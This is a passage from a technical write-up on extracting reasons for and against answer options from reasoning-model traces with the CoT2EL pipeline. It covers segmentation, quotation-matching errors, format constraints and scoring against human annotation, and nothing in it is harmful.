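| "but maybe the primary feeling is accomplishment" | oppose | support | |
| "Proud could also be there" | | | support |
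| "but maybe B is more directly related to the effort and success" | | support | oppose |
| "I think the best answer is B." | | support | |

These 14 units produce 18 triples, because four of them concern two options. "Accomplished", the model's answer, has eight supporting triples and none against it. "Relieved" has six for and one against, and "proud" has two for and one against. The substantial support for "relieved" fits the high rating that people gave it.

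Some parts of the trace, such as the repeated list of options and the question "Which one fits better here?", produce no triples because they give no reason for any option. Lee and colleagues have separate labels for restatements and for plans about what to do next, and a program could use such labels to remove these passages before extraction.

Premises are harder to place. "If Ash worked hard to retake and pass" doesn't support any feeling on its own. It matters because the next clause is about feeling accomplished. The table leaves such units out, although another annotator could reasonably attach this one to B. Definitions are also hard to place. The statement that pride concerns "satisfaction in one's own achievements" supports C only if a reader adds that passing the test was an achievement.

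### Comparisons, concessions, pronouns and retractions

A comparison such as "but maybe B is more directly related to the effort and success" needs two triples, one for B and one against C. The JSON format allows this because the same sentence can appear in several lists. But it doesn't record that the two entries came from one comparison, so anyone counting reasons may count that comparison twice.

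Other comparisons distinguish the options without favouring either. For example, the trace describes pride as an internal feeling and accomplishment as a feeling of having achieved something through effort. CoT2EL has no neutral stance, so a model that extracts this sentence has to label it as support or opposition.

In a concession, the writer accepts one point but gives more weight to another. *DiscoTrack* (2025), a benchmark for following the structure of texts, defines concession as a relation in which one unit seems incompatible with the other, but the other still holds. An example is "Relieved is possible, but maybe the primary feeling is accomplishment." The first clause alone supports A (relieved), but the full sentence ranks A below B (accomplishment).

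The size of the unit therefore affects the stance. If the model extracts the whole sentence as opposition to A and both segmenters cut at "but", the matching step can keep only one half. The second half has 48 characters and the full sentence has 70, so its similarity is 96/118, or about 0.81, compared with 0.46 for the first half. The triple becomes "but maybe the primary feeling is accomplishment", still marked as opposition to A. The admission that relief is possible is lost unless the model also listed it separately as support. Recording the relation between the two clauses would help, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding relations such as contrast in future work.

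Pronouns create a different problem because they can refer to words outside the unit. In "so passing now would alleviate that", "that" refers to the shame or disappointment of having failed, which the previous clause mentions. Without that clause, the unit barely makes sense, and nothing in it names an option. Another sentence in the trace begins "It's a bit similar to accomplished", where "it" means pride. A program that searched for option names would assign this sentence to B, although its subject is C.

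Replacing the pronoun with "the shame of failing" would make the statement clearer, but the statement would no longer be an exact quotation from the trace. It is safer to keep the original wording and store the unit's position with it, so that readers can see the text before it. A rewritten version, if useful, can go in a separate field.

Many traces contain outright retractions, though the Ash trace does not. For example, a trace might read, "Relief fits best. Wait, Ash did more than escape a worry, so relief is too weak." An extraction program might store the first sentence as support for A and the second as opposition to it. Because the triples form an unordered set, a reader can't tell from them that the second judgment replaced the first.

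Lee and colleagues designed their scheme partly for such cases. They divide a trace into short steps and connect them with 14 types of link. An "attack" link joins a step to a later one that contradicts or corrects it, and a "negative" link joins a step to a later expression of doubt. On average, the model checked an earlier step midway through its reasoning 19.1 times per trace and checked a complete answer 6.1 times.

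They also looked at cases where the model explicitly corrected itself. Another language model judged 64% of the steps valid before correction and 84% after. Many of the withdrawn statements were therefore valid, so a retracted reason isn't necessarily a bad one. Someone studying why people disagree may want to keep it. An account of the model's final position should at least label it as withdrawn.

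Finding these links automatically is still difficult, although two people working independently agreed very well on them (Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.92). Both received the same division into steps, so this score doesn't measure agreement on where to cut. Gemini 3 Pro reached an F1 of only 0.65 on the links, while a smaller Gemini model reached 0.87 on labelling the type of each step, so for now a program is better at recognising that a sentence expresses doubt than at identifying what the doubt is about.

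### Selecting sentences instead of copying them

CoT2EL needs its matching step because the model writes out the sentences it selects. Other designs avoid this. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (Amar, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to make a language model pick passages from a text.

One method is to number the sentences and have the model return only the numbers. For Ash, the output might be "A, support: 6, 12". The program then looks up the sentences, so the wording is always exact. Any model can do this, including one available only through a company's interface. *Reasoning Jury* similarly gives each step of a trace a numbered tag, which a model can cite when it claims to have found a flaw.

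As Amar and colleagues note, whole sentences are unsuitable when the relevant passage can be of any length. Traces contain many sentences like "Relieved is possible, but…", where each half needs its own entry. A natural compromise would be to split the trace into numbered discourse units first. The model would then choose from the same units that CoT2EL uses, with no need to match text afterwards. The model could still choose the wrong unit, option or stance.

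Restricted decoding, usually called constrained decoding, lets the model write out a passage but blocks any word that would depart from the trace. After "Passing the", for example, it could continue only with "test", because the trace contains no other continuation. The passage can be any length, and its wording is guaranteed to match the trace. The method requires control over how the model generates each word, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't offer, so it suits open-weight models that researchers run themselves.

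Amar and colleagues chose a third method, which is closer to CoT2EL. The model copies the passages, and if a copy isn't exact, a program looks for the source passage that matches it with the fewest words inserted, deleted or replaced. The search covers passages of any length, whereas CoT2EL considers only the units in U. The search can therefore keep a full concession together, but it can also return a fragment that starts or stops in an odd place. When they built a training set this way, they rejected passages they couldn't trace to the source, while CoT2EL's formula always returns some unit, however poor the match.

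Choosing the right passages is hard even when the model copies text accurately. Amar and colleagues tested several tasks, including one similar to extraction from traces, in which the model selects sentences that support or refute a medical claim. GPT-4 scored 58.6 out of 100 with a prompt alone. Llama-3-8B, a far smaller model, scored 66.0 after training on the task and 72.1 with additional synthetic examples. Current models may do better from a prompt, but a small extractor trained on annotated traces could still be cheaper and more accurate.

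When both the source and the required selection were long, models tended to select too little, and the team got better results by giving them one document at a time. Dividing a long trace into parts might help in the same way, but it could separate a reason from its later retraction.

### Claim graphs

A claim graph shows how reasons depend on each other, which a list of triples doesn't. Each claim is a point, and arrows lead from each premise to the conclusions based on it in the trace. For Ash, the graph could include the premise that had no place in the table, "Ash had to retake the test", with an arrow from it to the claim that passing feels like an accomplishment and another from that claim to option B.

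Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) built such graphs from traces of models solving grid puzzles such as Sudoku, where a typical claim is that a particular cell contains a 9. Their pipeline divides the trace into sentences, groups these into chunks, and looks for claims in each chunk in two ways. Hand-written pattern rules find claims in predictable wording, and a language model fills in missing details. Separately, a language model searches the same chunk without the rules, to catch claims the rules miss.

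The pipeline merges the two lists and removes duplicates. A language model then compares each claim with the nearby text and discards those that the text doesn't support. Next, the pipeline goes through the remaining claims in order. For each one, a smaller model receives the trace up to that point and the earlier claims, and either identifies the premises the claim follows from or marks it as simply stated. If a derivation needs a premise that the trace doesn't contain, the pipeline adds a placeholder for it.

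To check the arrows, the researchers examined 200 randomly chosen derivations by hand and found 151 (75.5%) fully correct. A single missing premise made the whole derivation count as wrong, and most of the errors were of this type. Invented connections were less common. With 200 cases, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

Repeated runs gave somewhat different graphs. The researchers extracted claims three times from each of three traces and measured the overlap between the resulting sets, where 1 means identical. The overlap averaged 0.98 for a trace from Qwen3 235B, 0.89 for one from Kimi K2 and 0.79 for one from DeepSeek V3.2. CoT2EL also relies on language models to pick out statements, so it would be worth running its extraction several times on the same trace.

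The method would be difficult to apply to everyday questions. Berdoz and colleagues had to define the possible types of claims and inferences separately for each puzzle, and they could check many claims against the puzzle's solution. An everyday claim, such as that passing a test takes away anxiety, can't be checked this way. A claim graph is worth the extra work when someone needs to know which premise an argument rests on, or which other claims lose support if the model withdraws a step. Numbered units are simpler for listing the reasons for and against each option.

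### CoT2EL and newer models

R1 and QwQ both date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full pipeline on newer models. The closest follow-up, *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), comes from the same group and tests seven open-weight reasoning models on the ChaosNLI data. Five are newer than R1 and QwQ, including Qwen3-30B, Olmo-3-32B and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers split each trace at sentence boundaries into ten consecutive segments and measured how the model's answer changed as it received more of them. This shows when the answer forms, but it doesn't test the extraction method because the segments aren't labelled with options or stances.

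There is some reason to expect CoT2EL to transfer. Lee and colleagues compared how often different types of steps and links occurred in traces from several models. R1 and QwQ were much more alike (a divergence of 0.010, where zero would mean identical patterns) than the two non-reasoning models, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-32B (0.083). gpt-oss-120b, a later model from a different company, also resembled R1 and QwQ.

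Traces with similar structure can still differ in wording. The program in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* needed a separate list of transition words for each model. CoT2EL's connective detector also relies on particular words, which it learned from edited English. Anyone using it on a new model should first compare its cuts with a manual split of a few traces, especially around words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often come just before a model revises its reasoning.

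## Extraction errors and how to repair them

A language model can change a statement while copying it from the trace, or copy it exactly but attach it to the wrong option or give it the wrong stance. Chen and colleagues sort the errors they found in CoT2EL's first output into three classes. Informativeness errors leave out key content or include unnecessary text, faithfulness errors reword the trace or add to it, and formatting errors affect the JSON structure.

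These classes are too broad to show how to fix an error. A swapped synonym and an invented reason are both faithfulness errors, but restoring the trace's wording fixes only the synonym, because the invented reason doesn't appear in the trace. The table below divides the errors into narrower types and illustrates them with made-up extraction mistakes from the Ash trace.

| Error | Example | Class |
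|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | "Passing the test could remove that anxiety." | Faithfulness |
| Changed strength or polarity | "Passing the test takes away that anxiety." (the trace has "might take away") | Faithfulness |
| Invented content | "Ash's parents will be pleased." | Faithfulness |
| Stitched quotation | The start of one sentence joined to the end of another | Faithfulness |
| Missing context | "so passing now would alleviate that" | Informativeness |
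| Surplus context | The whole paragraph about pride, as a single reason for C | Informativeness |
| Wrong option | "It's a bit similar to accomplished", under B instead of C | None |
| Wrong stance | "Proud could also be there", as opposition to C | None |
| Broken or incomplete JSON | No "oppose" list for C | Formatting |

Wrong-option and wrong-stance errors don't fit any of the three classes, although Chen and colleagues encountered both and adjusted the pipeline to reduce them. These errors are the hardest to detect automatically because the extracted text can still be an exact quotation.

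### Harmless and harmful paraphrases

One extraction error is paraphrasing the trace, such as writing "could remove that anxiety" where the trace has "might take away that anxiety." The reason is unchanged, but a text search for the extracted statement finds no exact match in the trace, only a passage that comes very close. Restoring the original wording fixes the error.

Small slips of this kind are common. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) had Gemini Flash 2.0 copy out the part of Slovak criminal verdicts that describes what the offender did. Of 100 copies they compared with the source, only 26 were identical, 71 were 95–99% similar, two were 90–94% similar, and one was 80–89% similar. The copies averaged about 1,250 characters, so if slips were equally likely at every character, about 5% of 50-character statements would contain one. This is only a rough guide,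 since the slips tended to involve special characters and uncommon legal terms.

Some newer models copy much less exactly. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, had models draft education plans from ten synthetic interviews and quote the parents' concerns. They then searched each interview for the quotations, ignoring differences in spacing and character encoding:

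| Model | Quotations found word for word |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 (47%) |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 13 of 32 (41%) |

The prompt asked for the parent's own words but didn't demand exact copying, so the low rates don't show that GPT-5.4 and Gemini can't copy. Ten of their 36 mismatches differed only in punctuation. The rate for Breeze-7B, a small model, rose from 25% to 81% after training on 582 examples that quoted exactly.

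The easiest remedy is to give clearer instructions. CoT2EL's prompt requests "all the original sentences" but gives no further instructions on copying. When Amar and colleagues built their training data, they also told models not to change spaces or punctuation and not to fix typos. But instructions don't guarantee exact copies. McCammon (2025) warns in *TimeStampEval* that leading models may write "won't" for "will not" even when a prompt explicitly asks for verbatim quotations. Long sources can make copying less accurate. In *REGen* (2025), GPT-4o failed to quote exactly when it received a full transcript.

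Other paraphrases change how strong a reason is. In the trace, passing the test "might" take away Ash's anxiety. Without "might", this possibility reads as a certainty. Dropping "maybe" from "maybe the primary feeling is accomplishment" has a similar effect. Such changes can distort later estimates of how strongly the trace favours each option. The worst error is losing or adding a "not", which reverses the meaning.

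A high similarity score doesn't rule out such changes. Slovak negates verbs with the two-letter prefix "ne-", and adding or dropping it in a 1,250-character passage would leave the similarity above 99%. The court study's figures therefore can't show whether the 71 nearly identical copies were all harmless.

A more useful test compares the words that control polarity and strength in the two versions. A program can list negations ("not", "never", "without"), hedges ("might", "maybe", "probably") and comparatives ("more", "less") and flag any difference. This will miss some changes, such as those in phrases like "fails to", but it takes almost no compute. Repairing a flagged statement means restoring the original text and rechecking the stance, since the model may have chosen it to fit the altered wording.

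### Invented and stitched quotations

If a model lists "Ash's parents will be pleased" as a reason for "proud", the statement has to be removed because nothing in the trace resembles it. None of the 100 copies in the court study fell below 80% similarity, so complete invention seems rare in that task, although the true rate could still be as high as 3%. That task was also easier than extracting reasons from a trace, because set phrases usually mark the start and end of the passage in a verdict, while a trace has no such markers around a reason for "proud".

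Asking for reasons for and against every option may lead the model to invent them when the trace has none on one side. The Ash trace, for example, contains no argument against "accomplished". Telling the model that a list can be empty helps. CoT2EL doesn't do this in its first prompt, which extracts the reasons, but the sample JSON in its second prompt includes an empty "oppose" list.

Models can leave a slot empty when the instructions allow it. Bendová and colleagues also tested Gemini on 200 difficult verdicts, and in 12% of them it reported finding no description of the offence. In nearly all these cases the wording took a form the prompt didn't cover, so the model missed real passages but didn't make up replacements. In McCammon's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 95–100% of the quotations that were absent from a transcript.

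Stitched quotations are harder to notice because every word comes from the source. McCammon gives an example from a related project, in which GPT-5 was asked to return the last three sentences of a speech about police officers who died after the attack on the US Capitol. It returned two consecutive sentences, skipped the next two, and added the last one, "That is not happening, and that is a shame." In the speech, the first "that" refers to a small gesture such as a plaque. In GPT-5's version, it refers to the families' wish for recognition from the people the officers rescued. GPT-5 completed more than 90% of these tasks, but McCammon doesn't report how many of the failures were stitched quotations.

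The Ash trace could lead to an even more damaging error. In one sentence, R1 writes that "Relieved is possible" but ranks accomplishment higher. In the next, it allows for pride, then adds "but maybe B is more directly related to the effort and success." An extracting model could join the start of the first sentence to the end of the second and produce "Relieved is possible, but maybe B is more directly related to the effort and success," which turns a comparison between B and C into one between B and A. A program that checks the two halves separately would find both in the trace and miss the error. To catch it, the program would have to search for the whole statement as one continuous passage.

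CoT2EL's matching step would make this error harder to notice. If both segmenters cut at "but", the closest unit is "but maybe B is more directly related to the effort and success", with a similarity of about 0.85. The program would store that clause as opposition to A, although it is a genuine quotation about B. A better repair is to split the statement at the join, find each half in the trace, and use the surrounding text to decide which option each half is about and what stance it takes.

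Restricted decoding can prevent stitching because it forces each word of a quotation to continue the same passage. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes a system that applies this restriction only while the model is quoting. An extraction program that did the same would let the model write the option and the stance freely.

### Too little or too much context

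An exact quotation can still mislead. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) describes a system that was asked what happened to the fourth member of Destiny's Child. It answered with a string of quotations from an interview with the singer LaTavia Roberson, beginning "I never left Destiny's Child", but didn't name her, so readers couldn't tell who was speaking.

The same problem occurs when a trace includes a view that the model's reasoning doesn't support. Suppose a trace contained "Someone might say Ash is proud because everyone doubted them, but the scenario doesn't mention that." The words "Ash is proud because everyone doubted them" are an exact quotation, but in isolation they look like the model's reason for C.

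Missing conditions are more common. The trace contains "If Ash worked hard to retake and pass, then feeling accomplished makes sense." On its own, the second clause means that accomplishment makes sense no matter what Ash did. CoT2EL can cause this error even when the model extracts the full sentence. If both segmenters cut before "then", the two clauses each have 38 characters, counting punctuation, so they tie at a similarity of 0.66. The program keeps one of them, depending on the order in which it considers them. If it keeps the condition, the stored reason for B is "If Ash worked hard to retake and pass", which isn't a reason.

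A statement may need more context if it starts with "so", "but" or "then", contains "that" or "it" with nothing to refer to, or follows a phrase such as "someone might say". Extending the passage backwards or forwards in the trace until it makes sense fixes this.

If an extracted passage contains too much context, the program should divide it into units and judge each one separately. A passage may need dividing if it is long or mentions several options. For example, the paragraph that begins with a definition of "proud" also includes the observation that both A and B are possible, so it shouldn't count as a single reason for C.

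CoT2EL's matching step keeps just one unit and loses the rest. Its scores can also make a real passage look invented. If the best unit is an exact part of a passage k times as long, and nothing else matches, the score is

Sim = 2|u| / (|u| + k|u|) = 2 / (k + 1)

A passage four times as long as the unit scores 0.4, even though the model copied every word correctly. An unrelated sentence could score about as high by chance. A program should therefore search the trace for the whole passage before comparing it with individual units.

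### Wrong options and wrong stances

Searching the trace cannot reveal that "It's a bit similar to accomplished" belongs under C and not B. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) describes the same limit in its own test, which searches accident narratives for each quotation that a model gives as evidence. Finding the quotation shows where it came from, but not whether it supports the concept attached to it.

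Some statements are assigned to the wrong option because of a labelling mistake. If the JSON wrongly pairs the letter B with "proud", a program can check the pair against the question's list of options and correct it, as CoT2EL does. To fix an error of interpretation, a person or another model has to read the statement in context and choose the options it concerns. That reader shouldn't see the original assignment, because it could influence the choice.

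If the model returns unit numbers instead of text, as suggested in the previous section, it can't paraphrase, but it may give the number of a neighbouring unit. In a trace that keeps switching between options, that unit may concern a different option. *BLT* (2023) tested GPT-4 on the reverse task, returning the text of a numbered line in a legal transcript. GPT-4 returned the right line in 78 of 100 cases. Adding a sentence that explained the line numbers raised this to 90, while telling the model not to include any text from the neighbouring lines lowered it to 62.

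Newer models still make these errors. McCammon asked models for the start and end times of quotations in a long transcript and counted answers that were exactly one sentence off. These made up 12–16% of answers when the transcript was in JSON and the question came after it. The rate fell to about 5% when the question came before the transcript and each sentence came before its times. For extraction from traces, a simple safeguard is to request the first few words of each unit along with its number, so that the program can detect an error when the two disagree.

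Wrong stances often come from concessions and comparisons. "Proud could also be there" mildly supports C, but the next clause prefers B, so a model may store both clauses as opposition to C. A program can flag any statement listed as both supporting and opposing the same option. It shouldn't flag a statement that supports one option and opposes another, since comparisons often do both. The person or model that rechecks the stance should be able to answer "neither", which CoT2EL's format doesn't allow.

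### Broken JSON and the cost of format constraints

JSON uses quotation marks to show where text begins and ends, so the quotation marks R1 puts around "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud" each need a backslash before them. If the model omits one, the file won't load. Files also fail to load when the model reaches its length limit before closing the last bracket.

Amar and colleagues lost a lot of data, partly for reasons like these. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro 17,500 instructions to select passages, and discarded an instruction if any of the three models returned an invalid format. Only 12,490 instructions (71%) remained. The share was 90% for medical abstracts and 55% for computer code, which is full of quotation marks and brackets. If the three models failed equally often and independently, each failed on about 11% of the instructions. But each prompt contained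 five instructions, so one malformed response could invalidate all five.

Those models date from 2024, and the newer ones in Chen and Ou's study did better. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 produced ten valid outputs out of ten, while Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Llama-4-Maverick produced nine each. The two invalid outputs broke content rules, with Llama marking several concerns as the main one and Gemini listing too few goals. A program that tests only whether the JSON loads would miss errors like these. For option-specific explanations, the program should also check that every option is present and has both lists.

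An empty "oppose" list for option B means that the model found nothing against it, whereas a missing list may mean that the output stopped early. Automatically closing the brackets of a broken file is therefore risky, because it can make an unfinished list look complete. In the court study, Gemini gave no usable output for five of 400 verdicts because they exceeded its length limit or triggered a safety filter. Such cases need another run and should not be counted as empty.

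Grammar-constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the rules of the JSON, so the output is valid as long as the model finishes it. Chen and Ou tested it on their trained Breeze-7B model with 55 further interviews. All 55 outputs were valid without the constraint, but only 51 were valid with it. In the other four, the model was still writing when it reached the 2,048-token limit, although it had needed fewer than 500 tokens for the same interviews without the constraint.

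The constraint may also have made the content slightly worse. On the ten original interviews, similarity to the plans that experts had checked was 0.779 without the constraint and 0.752 with it. Neither this difference (p = 0.061) nor the difference in valid outputs (p = 0.125) is statistically significant. Training may be partly responsible, since it cut off the end of 492 of the 582 examples and the model rarely saw a complete plan. Chen and Ou also cite a 2025 study by Schmidt and Cimiano in which the constraint improved extraction from reports of clinical trials. The effect of format constraints therefore seems to depend on the model and its training, so it makes sense to test a sample with and without them.

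CoT2EL converts the selected statements to JSON in a separate step, so the model that selects them doesn't have to follow the formatting rules. But two models then copy every statement, and either can change it, so any comparison with the trace should use the final JSON. If only the conversion fails, rerunning that step is enough.

### How the matching step can hide errors

CoT2EL's similarity score (twice the number of matching characters, divided by the total length of both strings) takes no account of which words differ. Some scores for possible changes show the problem:

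| Extracted statement | Unit in the trace | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Passing the test could remove that anxiety." | "Passing the test might take away that anxiety." | 0.74 | Same |
| "Passing the test takes away that anxiety." | "Passing the test might take away that anxiety." | 0.92 | Stronger |
| "relieved is possible" | "relieved is not possible" | 0.91 | Opposite |
| "Ash can't be proud of this" | "Ash cannot be proud of this" | 0.94 | Same |
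| "Ash can't be proud of this" | "Ash can be proud of this" | 0.96 | Opposite |

For "relieved is possible", all 20 characters match and the two strings have 44 characters in total, so the score is 2 × 20/44, or about 0.91. No cutoff separates the harmless changes in this table from the harmful ones. For example, a cutoff of 0.8 would reject the harmless paraphrase about anxiety and accept both reversals.

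If a model drops the "not" from "relieved is not possible", the matching step restores it. But the model has probably recorded its shortened version as support for option A, "relieved", and the matching step doesn't change the stance. "Relieved is not possible" is then listed as a reason in favour of "relieved".

The last two rows of the table show that matching can also reverse the meaning of an explanation. Suppose a trace first suggests that Ash can be proud of the result and later decides that Ash cannot. If the model shortens "cannot" to "can't" when it extracts the later sentence, the earlier sentence becomes the closer match, and the program stores that one instead. This error is plausible because McCammon lists contractions among the changes models typically make.

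Taking the best match also replaces an invented statement with a real quotation. The formula has no minimum score, so "Ash's parents will be pleased" would be replaced by whichever unit shares the most characters with it. This is an inference from the formula, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often it happens. A program based on the formula could add a minimum. Without one, every stored statement is in the trace after replacement, so searching the trace won't show which ones were originally invented.

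The aviation study measures exact quotation with a simple rate:

Grounding rate = (N_exact / N_evidence) × 100

The exact-match rate is N_exact / N_evidence, where N_evidence is the number of quotations the model produced and N_exact is the number that appear word for word in the source. For CoT2EL, this rate would have to be calculated before the matching step, because that step replaces the quotations with source text and the rate is always 100% afterwards. Keeping the model's original wording and the similarity score next to each replacement would make suspicious matches easy to find.

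Amar and colleagues, by contrast, discard statements without a close match. When a copy isn't exact, they accept the closest passage only if the number of token edits is at most 15% of the statement's length and no more than 10. They don't compare results with and without this step, but they tried looser limits, which made the search much slower with little or no benefit.

This rule would normally catch "Ash's parents will be pleased". It would also catch the stitched sentence about relief and B, which has 17 tokens including punctuation and needs at least three edits, one more than the rule allows. But it can still miss a dropped "not", because it allows at least one edit in any statement of seven tokens or more. If the trace has "Relief is not the main thing Ash would feel here" and the model leaves out "not", the resulting nine-word statement is one edit away from the source. The rule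 accepts it and again restores the word without correcting the stance. Statements of six tokens or fewer are safer because they have to match exactly.

When several passages are equally close, the rule selects the earliest. That is reasonable for news articles and medical abstracts, but in a trace the earliest passage may be an initial assessment that the model later dropped.

String matching works better for finding candidates for another check. McCammon used it to narrow a transcript of about 2,800 sentences to a short excerpt, then had a language model locate the quotation there. For altered quotations, this raised accuracy by 4 to 50 percentage points compared with having the model search the whole transcript, and the average cost per correct answer fell from 5.5 cents to less than half a cent. The savings would be smaller for traces, which are usually much shorter. A similar check could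 give a model the few closest passages with their context and ask which one, if any, has the same meaning as the extracted text, including negations and hedges.

### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with checks that a program can do with little compute and leave questions of meaning until the wording is settled. A statement that passes the exact match can skip the close match, but it still needs the checks that follow.

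1. **Schema.** Load the JSON and confirm that every option has the right letter and label and both a "support" and an "oppose" list. If anything is missing, run the conversion again. If that doesn't help, repeat the extraction.
2. **Exact match.** Search the whole trace for each statement as one continuous passage, ignoring differences in spacing and in the style of quotation marks. Record its position, or every position if it occurs more than once, and calculate the grounding rate.
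3. **Close match.** For the remaining statements, find the closest passages within a fixed limit, such as the one Amar and colleagues use. Compare negations, hedges and comparatives. Replace the statement with the source text, but keep the original wording and flag any change in meaning. Split stitched statements and check each part.
4. **Context.** Read the text on both sides. Add any missing condition, speaker or reference, cut out material about other options, and note whether the model later withdraws the statement.
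5. **Option.** Have a person or a second model decide which options the passage concerns, without showing them the original assignment.
6. **Stance.** For each of those options, decide whether the passage supports it, opposes it or does neither. This comes after the option because a comparison can support one option and oppose another.
7. **Rejection.** Remove statements that have no source in the trace or give no reason for or against any option. Keep a list of them with the reason for each rejection. If an option has lost all its statements, search the trace again for anything the model missed before recording the option as empty.

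## Checking the extracted statements against human annotation

To measure how well extraction works overall, a person has to mark the reasons in a set of traces and compare them with the program's. Chen and colleagues did this for CoT2EL on a small scale. Their scores show that the matching step brings the wording of the extracted reasons closer to the annotator's, but give little information about how many reasons the program missed.

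### Thirty traces and one annotator

Chen and colleagues picked ten traces at random from each of their three datasets, all written by DeepSeek R1. One trained annotator marked every passage that supported or opposed an option. The researchers then compared these passages with the program's statements before and after refinement, their term for the segmentation and matching steps. A score of 1 means identical:

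| Dataset | All statements, before | All statements, after | Support only, before | Support only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VariErr NLI | 0.682 | 0.811 | 0.699 | 0.830 |
| Social IQa | 0.790 | 0.876 | 0.817 | 0.882 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.820 | 0.868 | 0.843 | 0.875 |

The full score weights support and opposition equally, so one can calculate the scores for opposition alone from the table. After refinement, these are about 0.79, 0.87 and 0.86, only slightly below the support scores.

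The scores combine four kinds of similarity between an extracted statement A and an annotated passage B. One is word overlap, the share of word sequences found in either text that occur in both:

|Gₙ(A) ∩ Gₙ(B)| / |Gₙ(A) ∪ Gₙ(B)|

Here Gₙ is the set of sequences of n words, with n equal to 1, 2 or 3. A measure of grammar applies the same formula to part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, instead of words. A measure of meaning uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to sentences so that similar meanings get similar numbers. It takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

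(v_A · v_B) / (‖v_A‖ ‖v_B‖)

The last measure is based on edit distance, the number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn A into B:

1 − lev(A, B) / max(|A|, |B|)

The paraphrase from the previous section, "Passing the test could remove that anxiety," has a word overlap of 0.5 for single words, 0.3 for pairs and 0.1 for triples, and an edit score of about 0.72. These scores are all low for a harmless paraphrase.

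The published averages cover nine numbers: three for words, three for tags, two for embeddings (the cosine and one based on Euclidean distance) and one for edits. Words and grammar therefore make up two-thirds of the score, and meaning only two-ninths. Chen and colleagues also report an average that weights the four kinds equally, but the change in weighting makes little difference. On VariErr NLI, for example, the equally weighted average rises from 0.678 to 0.806.

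### The scoring rule

The rule compares the program's support and oppose lists for each option with the annotator's, so a question with k options has 2k pairs of lists. If both lists in a pair are empty, the pair scores 1. If only one is empty, it scores 0. Otherwise, each extracted statement e gets the similarity of its best match among the annotator's statements h, and the pair's score is the average:

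Score = (1/n) × Σ maxₕ sim(e, h)

where n is the number of extracted statements. The score for the trace is the average over all 2k pairs.

Suppose the annotator's lists are the 18 entries from the hand-divided Ash trace, and the program finds only four statements:

| Option and stance | Annotator | Program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (relieved), support | 6 statements | 1 of the 6, copied exactly | 1 |
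| A, oppose | 1 statement | The same statement | 1 |
| B (accomplished), support | 8 statements | 1 of the 8, copied exactly | 1 |
| B, oppose | None | None | 1 |
| C (proud), support | 2 statements | A paraphrase of 1 | 0.7 |
| C, oppose | 1 statement | None | 0 |

The total is 4.7/6, or 0.783, almost the same as the 0.790 that the real program scored on Social IQa before refinement. The imaginary program missed 14 of the 18 entries, so a score near 0.79 can't rule out that the real one missed as many.

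### What the scores can and can't show

The rule averages over the program's statements, so it penalises extra statements but not missing ones, unless a list is completely empty. One exactly matching statement in support of "accomplished" scores 1 whether the annotator marked one reason or eight. An easy improvement would be to also find the best match for each of the annotator's statements.

Empty lists also raise the average when a trace skips some options, as in the earlier CommonsenseQA example. *Fine-Grained Argument Unit Recognition and Classification* (Trautmann, Daxenberger and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect on sentences from the web in which annotators had marked arguments for and against topics such as nuclear energy. A sentence scored 1 if neither the annotators nor the program found an argument in it, so a baseline that never marked anything scored 0.46 on one test set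 and 0.38 on another.

Refinement also raises the scores almost automatically, because the annotator marked passages in the trace and the reference therefore consists of the trace's own words. Replacing "could remove" with "might take away" brings a statement closer to that reference without changing its meaning. In the table above, restoring the trace's wording of the reason for "proud" would raise the total from 0.783 to 0.833 without finding anything new. The matching step changes only the wording, so it can't improve the score of 0 given when only one of the two lists is empty. The whole gain from 0.682 to 0.811 on VariErr NLI must therefore come from new wording, although some of that wording may have restored content that the model had altered.

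On CommonsenseQA, even the evidence about meaning is mixed. After refinement, the cosine score rose from 0.841 to 0.868, but the Euclidean score fell from 0.786 to 0.772. This may be because cutting a statement down to a single discourse unit sometimes removed context that the annotator had kept.

Similar wording also doesn't reliably show whether a statement has been assigned to the right option. "Ash will feel relieved" and "Ash will feel proud" share three of their five distinct words, and they have the same grammar if the tagger labels both "relieved" and "proud" as adjectives. If the program puts the first sentence in the list for "proud" and the annotator's list for that option contains the second, the program gets substantial credit for a mistake.

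The scores suggest that the program and the annotator nearly always agreed on whether the trace contained any reason for or against an option. A pair with only one empty list scores 0 on every measure, so the highest of the nine averages limits how many such pairs there can be. The highest average, for single part-of-speech tags, is 0.912 on VariErr NLI, 0.920 on Social IQa and 0.919 on CommonsenseQA after refinement. If the researchers averaged each measure in the same way as the total, at most five of 60 pairs on VariErr NLI, four of 60 on Social IQa and eight of 100 on CommonsenseQA had only one empty list.

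Ten traces per dataset is a small sample, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The comparison before and after refinement is more reliable than the sample size suggests, because both versions come from the same traces. The absolute scores are less certain and also depend on one person's reading. In *Swiss4Arg* (2026), twelve annotators annotated arguments for and against Swiss ballot questions. Agreement between pairs of annotators on which statement a passage supported or attacked ranged from 0.30 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. With only one annotator, there is no way to tell how closely a second would have agreed with the reference.

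### How closely people agree

We can't expect a program to match an annotator much better than another careful person would. How well people agree depends on what they have to decide, so it helps to compare annotations separately on where a statement begins and ends, which option it is about, and what stance it takes toward that option.

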